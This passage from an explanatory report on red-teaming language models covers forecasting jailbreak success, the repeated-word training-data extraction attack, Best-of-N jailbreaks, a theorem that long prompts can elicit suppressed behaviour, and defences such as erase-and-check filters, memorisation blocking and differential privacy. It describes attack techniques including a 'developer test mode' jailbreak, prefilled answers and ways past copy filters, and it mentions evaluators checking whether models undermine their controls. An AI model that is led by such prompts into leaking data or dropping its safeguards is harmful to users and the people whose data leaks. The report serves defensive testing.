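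A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also estimated the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i. This chance can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a failure. If each of a million prompts had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be above 99.99%.

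These forecasts assume that the small and large sets of prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecasts can therefore predict failures from a larger number of similar prompts, but not from a new kind of prompt.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large test would produce none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether a program could still estimate the probability of such failures. They tried to estimate how often three small models, with one, two and four layers, would choose a particular token next when given random input from each of eight formulas.

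The researchers first ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) to learn the true probability of each output token, then chose tokens that came up between once in a billion and once in 100,000 times. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 times (about 65,000), so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

One approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then weights each success to correct for that choice. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original formula and q(x) under the new one, a success on x counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, if the new formula makes an input 10,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. One version of the method finds inputs likely to produce the token with a search adapted from the program that Zou and colleagues used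 to write nonsense jailbreak strings.

The other approach can make an estimate without finding a successful input. It records the model's internal state for each sample, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

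Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score penalises underestimates, which are falsely reassuring, more heavily. Importance sampling did best, recombining internal states came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), points out that the recombination method can give biased estimates because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, when they can still depend on each other.

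Recombination is still the more interesting idea for failures that nobody would think of, because importance sampling, like a red team, has to find an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can work back to the input. It is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular code, but easy to estimate how often that code appears.

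Neither method is close to estimating how often a commercial chatbot leaks private data. The experiments covered only single output tokens from tiny models, and each input token was chosen independently. When tokens are chosen this way, a long run of one word is normally so improbable that it would add almost nothing to the estimate.

### Success after many attempts

Best-of-N, the jailbreak that extracted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by randomly changing the prompt's text, succeeds on more requests as the number of attempts grows. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested it on 159 harmful requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of them when asked once in plain form, so a developer who tried each request once would have found almost no failures. It answered 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000.

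They found that the success rate S after N attempts roughly follows

−log S = a N^(−b).

The two higher figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, which would put success at roughly 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the result after 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points across models. For images and sound, where they forecast up to 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 points and 2.5 points respectively. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

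The formula may describe the set of requests more than the model. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Averaging over requests with very different values of p gives a much slower decline that can look like a power law, so a different mix of requests could give a different curve for the same model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that Best-of-N does not follow a clean power law, and that its departures at large N are consistent with the limited number of requests in the test sets.

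The number of attempts can also overstate how much was tested. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same answer, 10,000 attempts are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

### Right once and right every time

Models also score lower on easy questions when they have to answer correctly many times rather than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

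Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten answers in a row right only 74% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Failures are more common in this test than they would be in a random sample of easy questions because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and they also looked for failures that people would find absurd. That was a sensible way to build a difficult test, but the figures do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

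### Prompts outside the sample

Each of these estimates depends on where its prompts came from. Nasr and colleagues measured a copying rate of 0.02% with ordinary prompts to ChatGPT, based on 10,000 copied tokens out of 50 million. Those tokens make up at most 200 passages of 50 tokens. If there were 200 independent passages, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.017% to 0.023%. That estimate would be precise for ordinary prompts, but it would not have helped predict the rate for repeated-word prompts.

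Testing more ordinary prompts would have narrowed the margin of error without bringing the estimate any closer to the 3% for the repeated-word prompt. Good–Turing estimation has the same limitation. If a red team uses role play and disguised requests, the method estimates what more prompts of those kinds would find. A low estimate could mean that the model has few flaws left or that the team has run out of ideas.

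If testers know how their test prompts differ from real ones, they can correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of prompt they tested too little. Importance sampling uses the same correction, p/q, where p is how often a kind of prompt occurs in real use and q is how often it occurs in testing. The correction fails when q is zero, because no weight can make up for a kind of prompt that was never tested.

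The kinds of prompt that a test leaves out may be too rare to matter much for ordinary users. If one use in 100,000 involves such a prompt, and the model always fails on it, there will be 1,000 failures in 100 million uses. But an attacker who learns of that kind of prompt can send only prompts of that kind, and the model will fail every time.

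## What can be proved about complete testing

Statistical estimates give no information about kinds of prompt that the testers left out. A better method of estimation would not solve this. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that every estimate has a minimum error when the trigger for a failure is rare in testing but common in use. To rule out a failure completely, a tester has to check every input or prove that none of them can cause it.

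Checking every input to a model that only writes text is possible in principle, because its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. In practice there are too many inputs to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 different inputs of 50 tokens.

Complete testing is even harder for AI agents, which can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no procedure can sort all agents into safe and unsafe. Suppose an agent runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe if and only if the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a procedure does exist, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer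 can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

Both results are about agents in general. A developer might still prove that a particular agent is safe, for instance by showing that none of its tools could do the harm. But Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

### A long enough prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt will bring it back.

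They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text. Before any prompt, the probability of a text s is

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s),

where P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the initial weight of the bad source. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 to +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness. The theorem requires α to be above zero. It also requires the bad source's average score to be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Finally, the sources must stay distinguishable: for each new sentence drawn from the bad source, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ must average more than β, however much text came before.

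A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing from the bad source are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose the odds that the text comes from the bad source rather than the good one start at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad source. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by ten. Six sentences make the odds even, and nine make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad source. If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

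In general, there is a prompt of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/t) + log 4) sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + t. In the example, β is log 10, and for t = 0.01 the formula gives 8.6, so nine sentences are enough.

Some common defences make the attacker write a longer prompt but don't stop the attack. If the system generates n answers and returns the one with the best score, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences (three for 1,000 answers in the example). If standing instructions encourage good behaviour, the attacker must add text roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good source, which the attacker has to outweigh.

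### How realistic the assumptions are

A model's output can always be split into two sources on paper, but those sources may not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, a model might write an abusive sentence once in every million, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt could raise that probability. The theorem does not apply to this model because no source within it stays abusive from one sentence to the next. The claim that a long prompt can bring out *any* behaviour that still has some probability is therefore too strong. It is much more plausible for behaviour that persists once it starts, such as a persona.

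Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could not isolate a bad source inside the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted side of a trait such as agreeableness, then prompted the original with sentences from the copy. About three sentences changed the original's behaviour, close to their estimate from the theory. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

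Their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20, so each sentence multiplied the odds by about 150 at the low end and nearly 500 million at the high end. β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the model before alignment. They conjecture that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. These figures should be read cautiously, because a copy trained to behave badly will differ sharply from the original whether or not the original contains anything like it.

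A constant multiplier also fits poorly with many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues found that prompts with five invented conversations failed and prompts with 256 worked. If each conversation doubled the odds of success, 256 would multiply them by about 10^77, and far fewer would have been enough. Wolf and colleagues allow for a multiplier that weakens as the prompt grows, but the required length then follows a different formula. In that case, a limit on prompt length could offer real protection.

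The bigger limitation for a red team is that the theorem requires a behaviour that someone has already named and scored. The proof also constructs its prompt by sampling from the bad source, which a tester normally can't do. The theorem gives good reason to expect that successful prompts exist for known harms, but it would not have led anyone to the repeated-word prompt.

### Whether divergence fits the mixture

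A chat model could also be a mixture of an assistant and ordinary web text, which would be consistent with the Claude Opus 5 reports and the fine-tuning experiments.

The repeated word is harder to explain this way. Suppose the probability that the next word is "poem" is 99% for an obedient assistant and 90% for web text. Each repeat then multiplies the odds in favour of web text by 0.91, and 250 repeats make them about 20 billion times smaller. Repetition should therefore keep the model in its role as an assistant, which is the opposite of what happened. The probabilities might be the other way round, because assistant training contains hardly any long runs of one word, but a theory that fits either result doesn't explain much.

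The mixture also does not explain why the instruct model diverged after about 250 repeats of single-token words but did not diverge after several thousand repeats of longer words. The convergence theorem for repeated tokens explains this difference better, because it concerns how the model processes the prompt rather than which source the prompt resembles.

### Guarantees against added text

Developers cannot test a language model on every possible input. They can obtain guarantees about a narrow set of inputs, about the output or about the training process, but each kind of guarantee has drawbacks.

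Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee of the first type in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It covers attacks that add up to d tokens to a harmful request to disguise it, such as the optimised strings of Zou and colleagues. The paper's method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

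One of the shortened versions must be the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system will always block it, whatever ending of up to d tokens is added. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible endings of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter are enough to block such a request whichever one is used.

The method catches at least as many disguised requests as the filter catches plain ones. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of the plain AdvBench requests, and DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, caught all 120 held-out requests. The researchers did not need to run any attacks to establish these minimums.

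The number of times the filter has to run depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 50 tokens, it has to run 21 times if up to 20 extra tokens come at the end, and 811 times if they form one block anywhere. If six tokens could be scattered through the prompt, it would have to run about 18 million times. In the experiments, protection against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small filter. Each extra version of the prompt that the filter checks is another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly blocked about 3% of safe prompts. In a test, checking a random 30% of the versions still caught more than 90% of attacks, but without the guarantee.

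The guarantee does not cover a harmful request translated into Zulu or rephrased in the past tense, because deleting words cannot restore the original ones. It also does not cover the repeated-word prompt, because deleting tokens from it leaves a shorter request to repeat "poem", which contains nothing for a filter of harmful requests to flag.

A better prompt filter would not necessarily solve this in general. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt for some contrived models.

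### Blocking copies in the output

A developer that wants to stop a model copying its training data can check the model's output, whatever the prompt. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a check in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether the ten-token string it would complete is in a stored list of strings from the training data. If it is, the program sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

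The list is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored string but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a list of every ten-token string took up 40.5 gigabytes, and leaving out strings that appeared only once reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. The check had no noticeable effect on the model's performance in other tasks, although it also blocks common ten-token phrases.

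With a complete list, this check would have prevented every 50-token copy that Nasr and colleagues counted, whatever word the prompt repeated. The version in the main experiments stored only strings that occurred at least ten times. That is a sensible way to save space when blocking famous texts, which models are most likely to memorise, but it leaves out a private address that appears once.

A more basic problem is that near copies pass the check. When it blocked a token, the models sometimes misspelled a word or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised passage. In separate tests without the check, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close matches as well as exact ones. They warn that people might not recognise all the close matches as copies.

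GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. Users could turn on a filter that blocked suggestions matching public code, and it stopped Copilot from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake III*. But Copilot wrote out the function when the prompt had French variable names, or when each line began with a comment symbol. Some near copies got past the filter without these changes to the prompt, because Copilot changed the spacing or made small errors.

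Changing one word of memorised text may not protect personal data, because a model could alter the sentence around a phone number and leave the number intact.

### Limiting what training can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

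Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that the model would have been much the same without the example. To achieve this, developers limit how much each example can adjust the model during training, then add random noise to the combined adjustments. Users see the training data only through the finished model, so the bound applies to anything they can make it write, whether they use repeated words, nonsense strings or prompts that nobody has invented yet.

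Google's 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training at its release in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a random 16-digit number appears in only one sequence, and a model that had never seen it would have a 10^-16 chance of guessing it. Training on that sequence can raise the chance to at most e² × 10^-16 + 1.1 × 10^-10, or about one in nine billion.

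The guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example. For seven copies, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, and δ grows too. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. This is necessary for a useful model, but it also means a phone number copied across many websites has much less protection than one that appears once.

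Google also prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model produced no exact or close copies of the next 50 tokens, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had produced some. Such a test could be misleading on its own, as it was for ChatGPT, but the mathematical bound here does not depend on it.

Training with differential privacy produces a much less capable model. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the 2019 model GPT-2. The figures are percentages.

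| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), it averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training data and methods of Gemma 2.

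VaultGemma still seems to have no larger successor. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, names it as the model that Google pre-trained privately. Google has also used the software on models with several billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, which does not protect data that a model memorised earlier. VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover data that a company adds later. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) therefore includes it in tests of whether private pre-training affects how a model handles sensitive data in fine-tuning.

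## How test programmes can widen their coverage, and at what cost

A guarantee like VaultGemma's takes away much of a model's ability, so most developers still rely on testing. They could test more widely, often for little money, and past failures give some idea of what each extra measure would have caught.

### Base model, aligned model and product

An audit of ChatGPT's base model would probably have revealed its memorised text, since a related model without chat training completed most of the passages that the chat model could not. But the audit would not have shown that a user could extract this text from the chat model with a repeated-word prompt.

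The researchers who discovered the attack accept that a bad result on a base model can mislead. Every base model can write hate speech, for example, and alignment exists to prevent it, so a tester who finds hate speech there learns little about the chatbot. Memorised text is more concerning, because alignment hides it without removing it, and a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can bring it out again.

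Some failures appear only after a base model has been trained as an assistant or placed behind a filter. Claude Opus 5 seemed to complete users' unfinished messages, which is normal for a base model but a fault in an assistant. OpenAI's first filter missed two-token phrases, and only a test of the filtered system could have revealed this. Testing the base model, the assistant and the filtered system roughly triples the number of runs. Access is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders usually can't get the base model behind a commercial product.

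The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. By then its developer may have been using it internally for a long time.

### Listing forms as well as harms

Test plans usually start from a list of harms, and some add a second list. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the company Scale AI, describes a test set of 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. That makes 160 combinations, with fewer than 12 prompts each on average. Even if a model passes 12 independent tests of one combination, its failure rate there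 could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Adding a second list therefore requires many more prompts, or testers will know very little about each combination.

These tactics still start from a request for help with an attack. To include repeated-word prompts, a test list would need properties that a program can vary without regard to meaning, such as phrase length, number of copies, encoding and token rarity. Five settings for each of these four properties give 5^4 = 625 combinations. Software testers often choose a smaller set in which every pair of settings from different properties occurs together at least once, which here requires only 25 prompts.

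Testing every pair of settings suits failures that depend on two properties together. GPT-4 recited Genesis when a two-token phrase was repeated a very large number of times, and neither the phrase length nor the number of copies would have been enough alone. The designer still has to choose the right settings, since a plan that stopped at 1,000 copies might have missed this failure. The choice of token also matters, so each of the 25 prompts would need many versions. With 100 phrases for each, the plan would have 2,500 prompts.

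### Trying every token for $200

For single tokens, a tester can try the whole vocabulary. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo. Asking the model to repeat each of 100,000 tokens, and letting it write 1,000 tokens each time, would have cost about

100,000 × 1,000 × ($0.002 / 1,000) = $200.

A run of 1,000 tokens should have been long enough in many cases, since the related instruct model typically stopped repeating the word after about 250 copies. OpenAI could have flagged every answer that contained anything except the requested word, then searched its training data for the additional text.

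The test would have covered every token, but with only one wording of the request and one run per token. Ten runs of each token would have cost $2,000, still a trivial amount for a company with a hundred million weekly users.

There are 10 billion two-token phrases. Testing them all at the same price, with 2,048 copies of the phrase in each prompt and a 1,000-token answer, would have cost about $100 million. A random sample of 20,000 phrases would have cost about $200, and if one phrase in 1,000 caused a failure, the sample would have contained about 20 such phrases. A sample can therefore work well for finding out whether a kind of failure exists.

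The test was affordable, but somebody first had to think of asking for endless repetition, and the cost is easy to calculate only in hindsight. Going through a whole vocabulary was a more obvious idea, since Rumbelow and Watkins had done it with GPT-3 by early 2023. They asked the model to repeat each token, but not to keep repeating it.

### Random and guided searches

Fuzzing depends less on knowing about past failures. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, prompts of 20 random tokens made the chat version of LLaMA 2 produce memorised text 1.2% of the time. At that rate, 250 independent prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one example. The base model's rate was 10.8%, so 27 prompts would give the same chance.

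A fuzzer should also change ordinary prompts by repeating parts many times, cutting them short and re-encoding them. Repeating parts would have led towards the repeated-word failure, and cutting messages short would have produced inputs like those that confused Claude Opus 5. These operations are routine in software testing, so a designer could include them without knowing about either case.

Searches guided by a model's internals take far more computation per prompt. Ko and colleagues' program could test 51,200 candidate strings to produce one prompt, yet its prompts succeeded only about twice as often as random ones on the LLaMA 2 base model. A developer that only wants to know whether a model leaks text would probably do better to send thousands of random prompts.

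A model's internals are more useful for checking a repair, since Yona and colleagues used them to find inputs that a filter for repeated tokens would miss. Developers can also use them to identify likely glitch tokens before sending a prompt.

### Noticing the failure

A developer is much better placed to detect copied text than Nasr and colleagues were, because it has the training data, while they had to use a nine-terabyte substitute. It could check every answer from every red-team exercise for copied text, including exercises that test for other harms. Perez and colleagues did something close to this in 2022. Exact matching would have caught ChatGPT's longest copies, but near copies need a looser and less reliable measure.

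The developer can also watch for abrupt changes in the model's output probabilities. When the instruct model stopped repeating a word, the probability of another repeat fell sharply, and a program could flag such a drop without analysing the text. The detector would raise more false alarms in ordinary conversation, where a change of topic may be sensible.

People have to check the answers a detector flags, and their time may cost more than the queries. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is a real failure, and the detector catches every failure but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other answers. In a million answers, it would flag about 1,010, of which 10 would be real failures. Reading the flagged answers at one minute each would take about 17 hours.

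Scoring rules can also exclude some failures. Oathout and colleagues have graders judge what the user asked for before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer makes any request look malicious. The graders then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. This method is sensible for cyberattacks but poorly suited to a harmless request that returns a stranger's phone number. A programme that tests odd inputs needs a separate rule for harmful answers to innocent requests.

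### Old attacks on new models

Rerunning attacks that are already public takes the least effort. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports that an unmodified jailbreak, shared on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, then worked on V4-Pro every time. The prompt was worded as if it switched the model into a developer's test mode with no restrictions, and using it took about 15 minutes.

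Two attacks that FAR.AI developed itself each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One used an invented user with special authorisation and took about 45 minutes. The other took about two and a half hours and placed text at the start of the model's answer, so that the model appeared to have already judged the request safe.

DeepSeek could have caught the first attack by keeping a file of published jailbreaks and running them before release. Testing known jailbreaks doesn't reveal new ones, and a developer might train its model to refuse those exact prompts. The file should therefore include altered versions, as well as attacks that failed on earlier models.

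### Repetition tests in public tools

Public tools now include the repeated-word prompt. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe *garak*, an open-source scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that maps computer networks. Its "probes" send prompts to a model, and its "detectors" check the answers. Its "buffs" vary the prompts, as in fuzzing, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in Base64.

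According to its project page, garak has more than 190 probes and can test anything from a bare model to a complete application. Developers with no background in security use it too. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to a team that has just built a chatbot and has never heard of jailbreaking.

The standard repetition test in garak is narrow. According to the documentation, its main probe uses four strings by default: "poem", "company", "book" and "a". A longer version with 105 strings is switched off by default, although it needs only about 26 times as many prompts. Both versions mainly test for divergence, so a tester still has to check whether the resulting text is copied. The results for open models and Gemini showed that a model can diverge often and copy very little.

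Another probe reproduces Dropbox's attack. By default it uses two tokens, 1,024 repeats and three tests, whereas Dropbox sent 12,000 copies to GPT-4. It also defaults to OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so another company's model may split the chosen strings into different tokens. A tester who runs the probe with its default settings and finds no failures has learned little about repeated phrases in general.

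Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan makes an audit brittle and covers only part of what a model can receive, and that a keyword-based detector finds a single known problem. They added a probe that adapts its attacks to the target model's answers, but trained the attacking model on conversations that led to known kinds of failure.

Other tools have similar tests. Promptfoo's *Divergent Repetition Plugin* generates requests to repeat words, and ZAP, a security tool that also does fuzzing, has repetition and divergence prompts in its *Fuzz AI Files*. Developers therefore have little excuse for missing the original 2023 attack, but these tests would be much less likely to catch an unfamiliar input.

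### Outside evaluators, bounties and the law

People outside a company may think of inputs that its own staff would not. A bug bounty, in which a company pays for reports of flaws, could attract people like the Reddit user who made ChatGPT repeat a letter. The result depends on which flaws the bounty covers. A bounty for jailbreaks that produce weapons advice would pay nothing for a page of memorised text.

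In autumn 2026 two leading developers began to give outsiders much closer access. Anthropic started in September, when it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture will red-team models and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

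Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October and reports that the company gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic says it wants the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. A similar gap in understanding limited outsiders in 2023, when they had to use a related model to guess what ChatGPT's base model contained.

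OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for deception and manipulation.

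OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

None of these announcements describes a search for odd inputs or memorised text. Apollo Research and Transluce are looking for misaligned behaviour, which is a reasonable priority but would not lead them to try repeated-word prompts. Transluce's review comes closest, because an outsider reviewing the scope of a company's tests can ask what the tests leave out.

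Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Their methods must reflect the state of the art, but the article does not list the inputs to try. Systemic risk means harm on a large scale, so the duty might not cover a leak of a few dozen people's contact details.

### Whether strange inputs deserve the effort

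Based on tests of more than 100 products, Microsoft's red team argues that simple attacks matter most in practice. Real attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, so testers seldom need searches that require access to a model's weights. Critics of work on strange inputs also argue that users rarely send them, that the harm is often slight, and that skilled testers could be doing more useful work.

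Much of the evidence supports testing familiar attacks first. DeepSeek's safeguards failed against a copied role-play prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of a Harry Potter book when asked to continue it. The more unusual repeated-word attack exposed personal details of perhaps a few dozen people, and much of the text it extracted was already on the web. A small company with one tester should certainly start with known jailbreaks.

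The argument about scarce testers is weaker when a program generates the inputs, because people don't have to type random tokens themselves, and $200 of queries would not have displaced much other testing. People still have to check what the detectors flag, so automation saves only some of their time.

An odd input also becomes easy for others to use once someone publishes it. Discovering what the repeated-word prompt did took chance and expertise, but after publication Engadget's staff could obtain a stranger's contact details with one sentence. On a measure of attackers' costs, such as the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the prompt would have ranked among the cheapest attacks, at no more than about two cents per copied passage.

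Even without attackers, rare failures add up when many people use a model. If a hundred million people each had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 100 failures a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the failures are, which nobody can judge before finding them. Dropbox, for example, learned only later that the strange output it had reported might be training data.

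Current research priorities also weaken the critics' argument that more tests for leaks would take effort from work on practical attacks. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with outputs whose harm people may dispute, such as offensive speech. Only 19 dealt solely with failures that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, including leaks of private information and training data, and another 14 covered both. The effort for more leak tests could come from research on disputed harms instead.

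Developers can assign attacks that need judgement to human testers and use machines to try large numbers of odd inputs, so simple and strange attacks compete less than the argument suggests. They compete mainly for the time of the people who review and fix the problems that both kinds of testing find.

### What an honest coverage statement would contain

Feffer and colleagues also criticise how companies report red-teaming. They examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what to publish. Only three of the six released examples of harmful outputs, and none disclosed its full cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies offer it as an answer to every risk.

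They see some value in red-teaming because every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. For future exercises, they propose a list of questions about the model version, its safeguards, the testers, their resources and the results. They also want reports to name any significant risks that the testers knowingly left out.

For unusual inputs, the statement should describe the forms of input as well as the topics. Here is what it might contain for the hypothetical $200 test.

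| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One dated version of gpt-3.5-turbo, through the programming interface, with no standing instructions |
| Inputs | Every single token in the vocabulary, with one wording of the request to repeat it forever |
| Attempts | One run per token, up to 1,000 tokens long |
| Failure detector | Any text other than the repeated token, followed by a search for 50-token matches in the training data |
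| Unit of counting | Distinct copied passages, with the underlying vulnerabilities listed separately |
| Resources | About $200 in queries, plus the hours spent reviewing flagged answers |
| Not tested | Longer phrases, prompts with thousands of copies, other wordings, near copies, the base model and the ChatGPT website |
| Withheld | Personal details in the output, to protect the people concerned |

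A reader could see from this that the test did not cover Dropbox's later attack, but could not tell that from a claim that the company had "red-teamed the model for privacy".

Developers can legitimately withhold some of this, because a list of untested inputs could help an attacker, but they can still disclose that they have withheld something. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to do this, although its subject is how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.
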